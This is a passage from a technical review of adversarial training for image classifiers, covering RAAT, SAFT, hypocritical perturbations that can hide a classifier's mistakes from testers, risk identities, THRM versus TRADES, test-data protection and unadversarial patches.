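ReBAT is a 2023 method that also averages the network's weights over the course of training. Both accuracies rise in every row, so RAAT improves the trade-off relative to these baselines, though only by about a point. The natural gain on WideResNet-28-10, 0.05 points, is smaller than the variation between training runs. A method that combines weight averaging with learning from another network's outputs reaches 84.06% natural and 49.82% robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18. Its natural accuracy is higher than that of RAAT with ReBAT, but its robust accuracy is lower.

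On CIFAR-100, RAAT raised the natural accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 56.56% to 58.53% and its robust accuracy from 25.02% to 25.65%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, it raised robust accuracy by half a percentage point but did not improve natural accuracy.

Generated images have had a much larger effect than this change in training. In 2021, another group trained a PreActResNet-18 on 100 million of them and reached 87.35% natural and 58.50% robust accuracy, 4.6 and 6.8 points more than RAAT with ReBAT. Papers on training methods usually exclude extra data to keep comparisons fair, so their results are useful for comparing methods but not for finding the smallest achievable drop in natural accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 has a natural accuracy of about 93%, more than 9 points higher than the same design trained with RAAT.

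### Updating only a small share of the weights

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026), Wang, Ding and Wang tried to preserve accuracy by leaving most of a trained network unchanged. Their method, SAFT, starts from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. During one pass through the new training images, it records how strongly the adversarial loss would change with each weight. It then runs adversarial training on only the roughly 5% of weights with the largest average gradients.

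In ViT-B, a transformer for images, the selected weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. The researchers also took a network that had undergone full adversarial training and set the 5% of weights with the largest gradients to zero. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, but only to 39.48% when they zeroed a random 5% instead. Natural accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the weights with the largest gradients matter for recognising images in general, not only for robustness.

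The right baseline for the trade-off is adversarial training of all the weights, with the same network and loss. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, again evaluated with AutoAttack. MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified examples.

| Network and loss | All weights: natural | All weights: robust | SAFT: natural | SAFT: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, plain | 85.04% | 41.16% | 82.55% | 41.61% |
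| ViT-B, TRADES | 86.24% | 41.38% | 87.00% | 41.04% |
| ViT-B, MART | 75.91% | 44.73% | 70.68% | 40.50% |
| ViT-S, plain | 83.09% | 40.53% | 78.13% | 38.47% |
| Swin-B, plain | 72.00% | 35.92% | 67.37% | 33.20% |

SAFT never beats full training on both measures. In the first two rows it gains on one and loses on the other, which puts it at another point on the frontier, and in the remaining rows it is worse on both. The paper's claim that SAFT improves the frontier is true only in comparison with other methods that train few weights. The best known of these, LoRA, adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. With plain adversarial training on ViT-B, LoRA reaches 79.51% natural and 38.63% robust accuracy, both about 3 points below SAFT.

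In practice, SAFT modestly reduces memory use on ViT-B, from 6.55 to 5.58 gibibytes, but does not save time. The same ViT-B had a natural accuracy of 96.26% on CIFAR-10 before adversarial training. SAFT with the plain loss lowered that by 13.7 points, while full training lowered it by 11.2. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that the trade-off remains.

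## Perturbations that correct mistakes and the risk they define

Every network in these comparisons mislabels some unperturbed images. Some of these images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small perturbation can make the network classify them correctly. Tao and Chen (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Have Self-Knowledge?*, called the perturbed images hypocritical examples. They are the reverse of adversarial examples, in which a perturbation turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

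In one of Tao and Chen's demonstrations, ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, mistook a panda for a tripod. Changing the pixel values by at most 2/255 made it return "panda". A change within the same limit made it label another panda, which it had recognised, a "tennis ball". To find a correction, they run PGD in the opposite direction, so that each step lowers the cross-entropy of the true label instead of raising it.

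Two probabilities describe how often this can succeed. The hypocritical risk on all examples is

R_hyp(f) = Pr[ f(x′) = Y for some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε ].

The hypocritical risk on misclassified examples restricts this to the inputs that the classifier gets wrong:

R_hyp⁻(f) = Pr[ f(x′) = Y for some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε, given that f(X) ≠ Y ].

Tao and Chen defined only R_hyp⁻, the share of a classifier's mistakes that a perturbation can correct, which is undefined for a classifier that makes no mistakes. The later conference version of the work, *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), also uses R_hyp, the highest accuracy that helpful perturbations can produce. R_hyp includes every input the classifier already gets right, because the perturbation budget allows an input to be left unchanged. A perfect classifier therefore has an R_hyp of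 1, so a high R_hyp is not necessarily a flaw.

### How a correction does harm

An adversarial perturbation does harm as soon as the classifier acts on it, but a perturbation that corrects a mistake is harmless at first because the answer is right. It can do harm later if someone has judged the classifier by its answers to perturbed inputs and then relies on it for ordinary ones. Tao and Chen call the person behind correcting perturbations a false friend.

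Their example is the licensing of self-driving cars. A manufacturer may have to pass tests in set environments before its cars can use public roads. Someone who wanted a poor system to pass could add faint patterns to the stop signs on the test route, so that the car's network recognises signs it would otherwise miss. Signs on public roads don't have these patterns, so the network makes its old mistakes there even when no one is attacking it.

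The perturbation hid these mistakes from the tester but did not cause them. R_hyp⁻ is therefore the share of a classifier's faults that a test can miss when a false friend controls the test inputs. The harm depends on the test inputs being different from the inputs in use. If the patterns were on every stop sign, they would make the car safer.

Tao and Chen give the false friend the same powers as the usual attacker, including knowledge of the true labels. That is a strong assumption, though someone who helps prepare a test set may well know the labels.

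A tester who also measured robustness would be harder to fool. Suppose the friend alters only the images that the classifier gets wrong, and the tester then attacks the altered set with the same budget as the friend. The original of every corrected image lies within that budget, so the attack can undo every correction. Natural accuracy rises, but robust accuracy stays the same. Tao and Chen point out that this protection fails if the tester's budget is smaller than the friend's, because the friend can look for a correction that the weaker attack cannot undo.

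### Splitting the inputs into right and wrong

A classifier classifies a share 1 − R_nat of the unperturbed inputs correctly and misclassifies the remaining R_nat. Let R_adv⁺ be the adversarial risk on correctly classified examples, which is the share of those examples that an attacker can cause the classifier to misclassify. Tao and colleagues use this split to prove three identities (Theorems 4.3 to 4.5) that hold for every classifier, distribution and perturbation budget.

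Theorem 4.3 concerns adversarial risk:

R_adv = R_nat + (1 − R_nat)·R_adv⁺.

This is Zhang and colleagues' decomposition, with the boundary error written as the fraction of inputs the model classifies correctly times the fraction of those that an attacker can make it misclassify.

Theorem 4.4 applies the same reasoning to helpful perturbations:

R_hyp = (1 − R_nat) + R_nat·R_hyp⁻.

Every right input counts without any perturbation, and among the wrong inputs a share R_hyp⁻ counts.

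A CIFAR-10 network that Tao and colleagues trained with TRADES, at a stability weight of β = 5, provides a check. Its natural risk was 17.94%, its adversarial risk on correctly classified examples was 35.05%, and its hypocritical risk on misclassified examples was 76.81%. These rates give the following counts per 10,000 test images.

| Unperturbed image | Images | A perturbation reverses the outcome | No such perturbation found |
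|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 8,206 | 2,876 | 5,330 |
| Mislabelled | 1,794 | 1,378 | 416 |

Under attack, the network classifies 5,330 images correctly, a robust accuracy of 53.30%. With helpful perturbations, it classifies 8,206 + 1,378 = 9,584 images correctly, or 95.84%. Both figures match the accuracies that Tao and colleagues report. The network's natural accuracy is 82.06%, but a tester who saw only the helpfully perturbed images would think it about as accurate as an ordinarily trained network. The rates come from a search for perturbations, so a better search could lower the accuracy under attack and raise the accuracy with helpful perturbations.

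Theorem 4.5 concerns stability risk, the probability that a perturbation changes the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right:

R_sta(f) = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ f(X) for some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε ].

If the classifier is right about an input, any change of label is an error, so the stability risk on right inputs is R_adv⁺. If it is wrong, a change may lead to the true label or to another wrong one. Writing R_sta⁻ for the stability risk on misclassified examples gives

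R_sta = (1 − R_nat)·R_adv⁺ + R_nat·R_sta⁻.

The 2020 paper called this quantity reversible risk, but others had used it before. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use into three types, each comparing the classifier's label for the perturbed input with a different label. Prediction-change risk uses the classifier's label for the original input, so it is the same as stability risk. Corrupted-instance risk uses the true label of the original input, so it is adversarial risk as defined here. Error-region risk uses the true label of the perturbed input.

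All three definitions agree if perturbations within the budget never change the true label and the classifier is right about every unperturbed input. Diochnos and colleagues warn that neither condition holds in general, and they recommend the error-region definition. Even if the true label never changes, a classifier's mistakes can make its stability risk differ from its adversarial risk. Correctable mistakes can exist only if the classifier is wrong about some unperturbed inputs.

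### What adversarial risk leaves out

The formula for adversarial risk contains no term for correctable mistakes. Suppose two networks both have the natural risk and R_adv⁺ of the TRADES network above, but perturbations can correct all of the first network's mistakes and none of the second's. Both have an adversarial risk of 46.70%, and they would have the same scores on a leaderboard that reports only natural and robust accuracy. With a false friend's help, however, the first would appear 100% accurate and the second 82.06%.

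Stability risk covers changes in both directions. Subtracting the third identity from the first shows how it is related to adversarial risk:

R_adv = R_sta + R_nat·(1 − R_sta⁻).

The last term is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and whose prediction no perturbation can change. Adversarial risk is therefore the share of unstable inputs plus the share of stable mistakes, so stability risk cannot exceed it. This bound is slightly stronger than Bahmani's inequality, which bounds stability risk by the sum of natural and adversarial risk.

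A classifier that returns the same label for every input is perfectly stable but useless. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) gives this example and defines robustness at an input as stability together with a correct prediction. An objective that includes stability risk therefore also needs a term that rewards accuracy.

TRADES has such a pair of terms. If one replaces its two losses with the counts they stand for, it minimises R_nat + β·R_sta. At β = 1, this sum is

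R_nat + R_sta = R_adv + R_nat·R_sta⁻.

The extra term on the right counts the misclassified inputs whose predicted label a perturbation can change. Because TRADES penalises these too, Tao and Chen conclude that it is a candidate defence against false friends. Their conclusion applies to error counts, not to the losses that TRADES minimises in practice.

Comparing R_hyp⁻ between classifiers requires care because each classifier has its own set of mistakes. A false friend can raise the measured accuracy by R_nat·R_hyp⁻, which is 13.8 percentage points for the TRADES network. A classifier that errs on 5% of inputs, all of them correctable, has a higher R_hyp⁻ than the TRADES network (100% versus 76.8%), but a false friend can raise its accuracy by only five points.

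### Bounds on the share of correctable mistakes

Training cannot minimise R_hyp⁻ directly, so Tao and Chen derived two upper bounds that are easier to turn into a loss. Let x_hyp be the perturbed input that the false friend ends up with. It is a corrected input if the budget contains one, and otherwise it is wherever the failed search stopped. Then

R_hyp⁻ ≤ Pr[ f(x_hyp) ≠ f(X), given that f(X) ≠ Y ] ≤ R_sta⁻.

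The first inequality holds because a correction always changes the prediction. The second holds because R_sta⁻ counts an input if any perturbation within the budget changes its label, and x_hyp is one such perturbation.

Suppose a network makes 100 mistakes on photographs of ten kinds of animal. A perturbation can correct 60 of them. For another 10, the friend's search fails but ends on a different wrong label, such as "deer" for a cat first labelled "dog". For 15 more, the friend's search leaves the label unchanged, but some other perturbation would produce a different wrong label. No perturbation can change the remaining 15 labels. The three quantities in the chain are then 60%, 70% and 85%.

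The last bound can be as loose as possible. If every input is a cat and the classifier alternates between "dog" and "deer" over distances shorter than the budget, then R_sta⁻ is 1 and R_hyp⁻ is 0. With only two labels this cannot happen. A wrong prediction can change only to the true label, so all three quantities are equal. In that case the second and third identities also give

R_sta = R_adv + R_hyp − 1,

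which is the accuracy under help minus the accuracy under attack. With more labels, this difference is a lower bound on stability risk. For the TRADES network, it shows that a perturbation can change the prediction for at least 42.54% of the images. The 416 mislabelled images that the search could not correct might still change from one wrong label to another, which would raise the figure to at most 46.70% if the searches had missed nothing.

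Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, classify training images by how an attack changes the network's label, and they treat a change from one wrong label to another as a separate case. An image that the network labels correctly can stay correct or become wrong. An image it mislabels can keep its wrong label, get the correct one or get a different wrong one.

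They used these five cases to study a breakdown in adversarial training with a one-step attack, which needs less computation than PGD. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around the 91st pass through the training images, the network suddenly began to resist the one-step attack on those images but lost almost all its robustness to PGD on test images. At the same time, the one-step attack began to correct the network's predictions on most of the training images it had misclassified. Because the perturbations were correcting mistakes instead of increasing the loss as intended, the network no longer trained on difficult examples.

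The looser upper bound, which uses stability risk, leads to the training method TRADES, and the tighter one leads to THRM ("Tradeoff for Hypocritical Risk Minimization"), which penalises only the changes in prediction that the false friend's search produces. One step in the derivation of THRM is rough, because the bound is a rate among the mistakes while the penalty is an average over all inputs. The two differ by a factor of R_nat, which Tao and Chen absorb into the penalty's multiplier even though R_nat changes during training. A network can therefore lower the penalty by making fewer mistakes, even if the correctable share of them stays the same.

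Neither bound is a certificate, because computing R_sta⁻ exactly for a deep network is also intractable. The share of mistakes that PGD corrects is only a lower bound on R_hyp⁻. For an upper bound, Tao and colleagues used a network in which every unit outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its inputs and a stored list of numbers, plus a constant. If no input number changes by more than ε, no unit's output does either, in any layer, including the final scores. A perturbation can therefore raise the true label's score by at most ε and lower the wrong label's by at most ε, so it cannot put the true label ahead if the wrong one leads by 2ε or more.

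One network of this kind had a natural accuracy of 56.66% on CIFAR-10, and PGD corrected 47.07% of its mistakes. The certificate proved that no method could correct more than 62.76% of them. A false friend could therefore raise the network's accuracy to at least 77.06% and at most 83.86%.

### Stripes with noisy labels

The identities hold for any single classifier, so they cannot show whether low natural risk and low hypocritical risk conflict. To examine this, Tao and Chen adapted an example from Zhang and colleagues in which labels alternate between stripes. The Bayes classifier makes no mistakes in the original example, so R_hyp⁻ is undefined for it. Tao and Chen therefore added noise to half of the stripes.

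Inputs are again uniform between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into stripes of width ε. In the odd stripes, starting with the first, the label is +1 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. In the even stripes, the label is always +1.

The Bayes classifier returns −1 in the odd stripes and +1 in the even ones. Its only mistakes are in the odd stripes, where a quarter of the inputs have the label +1. Half of the stripes are odd, so its natural risk is 1/8. Moving a misclassified input by ε takes it into an even stripe, where the classifier returns +1, so a perturbation can correct every mistake.

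A classifier that always returns +1 misclassifies three quarters of the inputs in the odd stripes, which gives it a natural risk of 3/8. No perturbation changes its output, so none of its mistakes are correctable. The table also includes a classifier that follows the Bayes rule on the left half of the line and returns +1 on the right half, where each half is assumed to contain an even number of stripes.

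| Classifier | R_nat | R_hyp⁻ | R_adv | R_hyp | R_sta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bayes on the left half, +1 on the right | 1/4 | 1/4 | 11/16 | 13/16 | 1/2 |
| Always +1 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 |

With a false friend's help, the Bayes classifier appears perfect, although its true accuracy is 87.5%. The constant classifier's measured accuracy is always its true accuracy, 62.5%. A buyer who saw only results obtained with the false friend's help would overrate the Bayes classifier but would still be right to choose it.

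A pairing argument like the one for the original stripes shows that every classifier faces this conflict. Pair each input x in an odd stripe with x + ε in the next even stripe. If the classifier returns −1 for x and +1 for x + ε, the average natural risk of the pair is 1/8. For any other combination of labels, it is at least 3/8. With a share s of pairs of the first kind,

R_nat ≥ s/8 + 3(1 − s)/8, so s ≥ (3 − 8·R_nat)/2.

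All mistakes in pairs of the first kind are correctable, and they make up s/8 of all inputs. Dividing by R_nat gives

R_hyp⁻ ≥ 3/(16·R_nat) − 1/2.

The three classifiers in the table reach this bound exactly. A classifier with a natural risk of 20% must have at least 44% correctable mistakes, no matter how complex it is or how much data it learned from.

The trade-off between natural risk and hypocritical risk on misclassified examples is therefore unavoidable for this distribution. The proof depends on the most probable label changing within the budget, as it did in the original stripes. Gaps wider than 2ε between the stripes would again remove the conflict, even with noisy labels. A classifier could then have the lowest possible natural risk, 1/8, and no correctable mistakes, because each mistake would lie more than ε from any input with a different predicted label.

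### A circle cut by a straight line

In the striped example, the constant classifier minimises both adversarial and hypocritical risk. Tao and colleagues call this a coincidence and give a second example in which the two risks move in opposite directions.

Inputs are drawn uniformly from a unit square. The true label is +1 inside a circle of radius 0.4 around the square's centre and −1 outside it. The classifier returns +1 above a horizontal line at height b and −1 below it. Perturbations have ℓ2 norm at most 0.1. The table gives the two risks for five values of b.

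| Height b | R_nat | R_adv⁺ | R_hyp⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.7% | 22.6% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 39.4% | 18.5% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.7 | 60.6% | 22.4% | 18.5% |
| 0.9 | 60.3% | 16.0% | 22.6% |

Whenever one risk rises from one row to the next, the other falls. Tao and Chen plotted both risks for every height from 0 to 1 and found the same pattern almost everywhere.

The third identity explains why. A perturbation can change the prediction only for inputs within 0.1 of the line. For any b between 0.1 and 0.9, these inputs form a band that covers 20% of the square, so the stability risk is always 20%. With two labels, R_sta⁻ equals R_hyp⁻, and the identity becomes

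(1 − R_nat)·R_adv⁺ + R_nat·R_hyp⁻ = 0.2.

One risk is a rate among correctly classified inputs, and the other is a rate among misclassified inputs. Their average, weighted by group size, is fixed at 20%, so if one is above 20%, the other must be below. Moving the line changes only how the band divides between correct answers that a perturbation can spoil and mistakes that a perturbation can hide.

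This example proves less than the stripes do, because it compares only horizontal lines, which all fit the circle badly and have a natural risk of at least about 37%. A classifier that returns +1 inside a circle of radius 0.35 around the same centre has a natural risk of 11.8%. Adversarial perturbations can turn 36.5% of its correct answers into mistakes, and helpful perturbations can correct all of its mistakes, because its mistakes lie in a ring 0.05 wide along the decision boundary. Both rates are higher than for any of the lines, and both are zero for a constant classifier. Across a wider choice of classifiers, the two risks can therefore rise and fall together.

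The smaller circle also shows why neither rate is enough to choose a classifier. Its total adversarial risk is 44.0%, compared with 50.6% for the line at 0.3, because it makes far fewer mistakes before any perturbation.

Trained networks also don't necessarily behave like the lines. Tao and Chen found that adversarial training lowered the share of mistakes that a perturbation could correct, even though the training objective has no term for correctable mistakes.

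## Test images altered to hide a model's mistakes

A false friend is a serious threat only if small changes to test images can make a poor classifier look good. Tao and colleagues tested this on five kinds of deficient model, using several network designs and four image datasets. The models included networks with random, untrained weights and networks trained on random labels or tampered images. The researchers tested each model on the original test images and on copies altered to push it towards the correct label.

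One ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, so it learned nothing useful for classifying new images. It classified 9.8% of the original test images correctly, about the same as guessing. On the perturbed copies it scored 100%, the same as a properly trained ResNet-18 scores on images perturbed in this way, so a tester who saw only the perturbed images could not have told the two models apart.

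Training on random labels probably made it easier to correct this network's mistakes by slightly altering the test images. To fit those labels, the network had to assign unrelated labels to similar images, which divides the input space into many small regions. Almost any image is then likely to be close to a region with the correct label.

### Untrained and ordinary networks

Tao and Chen had already compared untrained networks with normally trained ones in 2020. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies for a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs. A multilayer perceptron is a simple network in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer.

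| Network | Training | Original images | With a false friend | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | None | 9.9% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Ordinary | 45.1% | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 8.7% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet | None | 10.0% | 13.8% | 6.9% |
| Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 95.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

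Altering test images to hide mistakes can even reverse the ranking of two models. On such images, the untrained perceptron scored higher than the trained one, although its true accuracy was 35 points lower.

The untrained ResNets' mistakes were hard to hide with perturbations simply because such networks can give nearly every image the same label. Tao and Chen found that this happens because their starting weights are badly scaled. The networks then behave like the constant classifier in the striped example, whose predictions no perturbation can change.

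The results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, were similar. The accuracy of an untrained VGG-16, an older image network, rose from 0.1% to 100%, while that of an untrained ResNet-152 stayed at 0.1% in one run. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training rose from 76.1% to 99.9%. The budget was 16/255, four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so these results are weaker evidence about barely visible changes than the CIFAR-10 results.

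### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training reduces the problem but leaves most of it. Tao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD. Its natural accuracy was 84.08%, but helpful perturbations to the test images raised its measured accuracy to 96.92%, hiding about 81% of its mistakes.

Adversarial training was less effective against a false friend with a larger budget, and it raised natural risk more. In Tao and Chen's experiments with Wide ResNets, a false friend with a budget of only 1/255 could correct 99.3% of an ordinary network's mistakes. Adversarial training at that budget lowered the share to 62.6% and raised natural risk from 4.9% to 5.3%. At 8/255, adversarial training left 93.1% of mistakes correctable and raised natural risk from 4.7% to 14.2%.

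### Why the true label is easier to reach

Tao and colleagues found that correcting a mistake succeeds more often than changing a prediction to a class chosen in advance. This is probably because a trained network usually has some evidence for the true label even when it gets an image wrong.

Suppose a network classifies an image of a cat and gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.4 and "truck" 0.001. The difference between two classes' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the score for "cat" is 0.22 below the score for "dog", and the score for "truck" is 6.2 below it. A perturbation that can change the difference between any two scores by up to 2 can change the network's answer to "cat" but not to "truck".

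This explanation cannot apply to the network trained on random labels, because its second-ranked label is no more related to the true label than its first. That network must be so sensitive that changes within the perturbation budget can switch its prediction to almost any label.

### A training objective for false friends

THRM, the training method that Tao and Chen designed against false friends, starts from the tighter of their two upper bounds on hypocritical risk. It aims to minimise

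R_nat(f) + β·Pr[ f(x_hyp) ≠ f(X), given that f(X) ≠ Y ],

where x_hyp is the image that the false friend's search produces. With the factor R_nat absorbed into β and smooth losses in place of the two error counts, as in TRADES, the objective becomes the average of

−log p_Y(X) + β·KL( p(X) ‖ p(x_hyp) ).

TRADES has the same form as THRM, but its penalty uses the perturbed image that changes the model's output the most, rather than the one that makes the true label most probable.

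In practice the search also perturbs training images that the network already gets right, making it more confident about them. The penalty on those images is usually tiny. If a perturbation raises the true label's probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 in a two-label problem, the KL divergence is 0.0014. An attack that lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.1 gives a divergence of 2.29, over 1,600 times as much. This is probably why THRM needs much larger weights than TRADES. Tao and Chen raised β to 2,000 on CIFAR-10 and 7,000 on MNIST for THRM, but only to 210 and 500 for TRADES.

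### THRM and TRADES at similar natural risk

The 2022 paper compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. The fourth column shows how far a false friend can raise the measured accuracy.

| Training | Natural risk | Mistakes a perturbation can correct | Gain from help | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 5 | 17.94% | 76.81% | 13.8 points | 53.30% |
| THRM, β = 40 | 18.81% | 69.06% | 13.0 points | 40.80% |

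THRM leaves a smaller share of mistakes correctable than TRADES does, but it makes slightly more mistakes. As a result, a false friend gains only 0.8 points less with THRM, while robust accuracy is 12.5 points lower. This makes THRM the worse choice unless false friends are the only concern.

A larger weight does not help much either. With TRADES at β = 80, perturbations could correct only 40.99% of mistakes, but natural risk was 33.47%. A false friend could therefore still lower the apparent error rate by 13.7 points, almost exactly as much as at β = 5.

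### What changes as the weight grows

Tao and Chen's earlier experiments cover many more values of β. The next table shows averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255. R_adv⁺ is the share of correct answers that an attack can make wrong, and R_hyp⁻ is the share of wrong answers that altering the image can correct.

| Training | β | R_nat | R_adv⁺ | R_hyp⁻ | Gain from help |
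|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.1 | 5.4% | 23.4% | 90.6% | 4.9 points |
| TRADES | 1 | 6.3% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 4.7 points |
| TRADES | 10 | 9.4% | 11.2% | 58.6% | 5.5 points |
| TRADES | 50 | 11.1% | 9.0% | 48.0% | 5.3 points |
| TRADES | 210 | 14.6% | 7.7% | 32.7% | 4.8 points |
| THRM | 1 | 4.7% | 55.4% | 99.5% | 4.6 points |
| THRM | 10 | 5.3% | 27.5% | 92.7% | 4.9 points |
| THRM | 100 | 6.5% | 15.1% | 76.2% | 5.0 points |
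| THRM | 300 | 9.4% | 11.8% | 59.9% | 5.6 points |
| THRM | 1,000 | 14.0% | 10.4% | 42.3% | 5.9 points |

As β increases, natural risk rises under both methods, while R_adv⁺ and R_hyp⁻ both fall. These two shares therefore do not trade off against each other here, unlike in the example of the circle and the line. THRM made the networks more robust to attack even though its penalty uses no adversarial examples.

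In the last column, however, correctable mistakes stay at about 5% of all images, whatever the weight. R_hyp⁻ falls because the networks make more mistakes that the search cannot correct. Under TRADES, such mistakes grow from 0.5% of all images at β = 0.1 to 9.8% at β = 210.

That still has some value to a tester with a fixed pass mark. The TRADES network at β = 210 is 85.4% accurate and appears 90.2% accurate when the test images are altered to hide its mistakes, so it would fail a test that requires 95%. A less stable network with the same true accuracy might appear perfect. But a manufacturer who wants to cheat on such a test has no reason to use either training method.

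In the 2020 results, TRADES does better than THRM on CIFAR-10 once the weights are large. The two methods perform about equally up to a natural risk of about 10%. At a natural risk of nearly 12%, 44.3% of mistakes can be corrected by altering the image with TRADES, compared with 50.6% with THRM. At the larger budget of 8/255 and a natural risk of about 20%, the shares are 74.4% for TRADES and 93.9% for THRM.

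The order was reversed on MNIST, where THRM left 22.6% of mistakes correctable and TRADES left 30.6%, at a natural risk of about 9%. Both figures varied by several points between runs. However, an attacker could spoil about 25% of the THRM networks' correct answers, compared with about 5% for TRADES. Tao and Chen suggest that on harder tasks, learning to resist attacks also helps a network resist false friends on new images.

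The 2022 comparison does not fit this pattern, because THRM has the smaller correctable share on CIFAR-10 there. The training set-ups clearly differed, since THRM's natural risk was 16.3% at β = 150 in the earlier work and 18.81% at β = 40 in the later one. So which method protects better against false friends on CIFAR-10 seems to depend on details of the network and its training.

### Independent evidence

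In *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied the same kind of perturbation for a different purpose. They searched near each image for points with the lowest possible loss, whether or not the network had classified the image correctly. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an average loss of about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 test images, and small changes easily brought this close to zero. Losses that low were harder to reach with adversarially trained networks. These experiments measured loss instead of accuracy, so they support the mechanism behind the false-friend results but don't repeat the test.

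Li and colleagues also trained networks with an objective very close to THRM's. Their robust accuracy was far above the roughly 0% of ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but well below that of TRADES. It also declined late in training, a sign that the networks were fitting their training images too closely. THRM's robust accuracy was also low in the 2022 comparison.

Helpful perturbations turned out to be more useful when combined with harmful ones. Li and colleagues noticed that the search in TRADES finds both kinds, but that fewer than half of its perturbed images are helpful, and this share shrinks during training. Their method, squeeze training, makes one copy of each image that raises the true label's probability and one that lowers it. It then penalises the difference between the network's outputs for the two copies. The output for the original image only has to be correct,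 and nothing pulls it directly towards the output for the harmful copy.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 83.10% natural accuracy and 50.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with squeeze training, compared with 82.41% and 49.37% with TRADES. These are averages of seven runs, and the differences are several times larger than the uncertainty. On a larger Wide ResNet, natural accuracy rose by only 0.1 points and robust accuracy by 0.6. Penalising both directions improves the trade-off slightly, about as much as other changes to the training objective have.

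### Mistakes that no perturbation can correct

A tester who needs a guarantee can use one of the ℓ∞-distance networks that Tao and colleagues tested, whose scores each change by at most the perturbation budget.

A false friend can therefore close a lead of less than 2ε at most. If g_i is the score for label i, this gives

R_hyp⁻(f) ≤ Pr[ max_i g_i(X) − g_Y(X) < 2ε, given that f(X) ≠ Y ].

With ε = 8/255, no perturbation can correct a wrong label that leads the true one by 0.07, because the lead can shrink by at most 2ε, or about 0.063. If the lead is 0.05, a perturbation might correct the label. The bound counts all such cases as correctable, although correcting one may require a single perturbation that raises the true label's score and lowers the wrong label's score by the full ε each. Checking an image takes one run of the network.

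For the network with 56.66% natural accuracy, the bound shows that no method can correct more than 62.76% of its mistakes. That leaves at least 37.24% uncorrected, which the paper describes as nearly half. A network of the same design trained on tampered images gave almost the same result. It had 55.62% natural accuracy, PGD corrected 47.25% of its mistakes, and the bound was 62.51%.

The first of these networks has a guarantee, but its natural risk was about ten points higher than that of the TRADES network with β = 80. PGD also corrected a larger share of the first network's mistakes, 47.07% against 40.99%. However, nobody has proved that a stronger search would not correct more of the TRADES network's mistakes.

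### How realistic the threat is

These experiments give the false friend full access to the network's weights and to the true labels. Access to the weights may not always be necessary, because Tao and Chen found that images altered to help one ordinarily trained network often help another, so a false friend could prepare them on a substitute network. The altered images transferred poorly from ordinarily trained to adversarially trained networks, and between untrained and trained networks. They may also raise the scores of competing products, which would work against the false friend.

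The comparisons of THRM and TRADES used only small images, so they don't show how well either method would limit a false friend on full-size photographs. All the perturbations were also changes to digital files, whereas a pattern on a real stop sign would have to work from many angles and distances and in different light.

### Protecting the test data

Training a network to be stable leaves much of the problem unsolved, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, so it also matters who can change the test images. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) recommends cryptographic protection for datasets that developers get from a trusted source, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed in transit. The supplier can, for example, compute a short fingerprint of the files and sign it. Changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint, so the recipient can detect alterations that are too small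 to see.

The same paper points out that testing can reveal poisoned training data, because poisoning usually lowers accuracy. A false friend could defeat that check by altering the test images to hide the errors of a network trained on tampered images, which was one of the five kinds of deficient model.

A signature shows only that the files have not changed since the supplier signed them, so it does not protect against a supplier who altered the images before signing. Testers could reduce that risk by collecting some test images themselves, or by keeping the network's weights from the people who prepare the test. They could also run an ordinary network of known accuracy on the same images. An unexplained jump in its score would suggest that the images had been altered, because helpful perturbations often transfer between ordinary networks, but a normal score would not prove that the images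 were clean.

A robustness test with a large enough budget would also expose many of the mistakes that the altered images hide. None of the checks on files would catch a pattern that someone put on the object before the camera recorded it.

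## Objects and training images altered to help a classifier

An object's maker can also put such a pattern on it openly and permanently, so that cameras recognise the object more reliably in ordinary use.

### Patches and textures

In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed objects of this kind for networks that were already trained. Their premise is that the designer of a system often controls the objects as well as the network, as when a drone operator owns the landing pad. The operator could paint the pad bright yellow because people see that color easily, but Salman and colleagues instead used the network's gradients to choose the pattern.

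For a patch, which is a flat sticker for one class, they start from random pixels and repeat four steps:

1. Take a training image of that class.
2. Paste the patch onto it at a random position, size and angle.
3. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the patch's pixels.
4. Change those pixels by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

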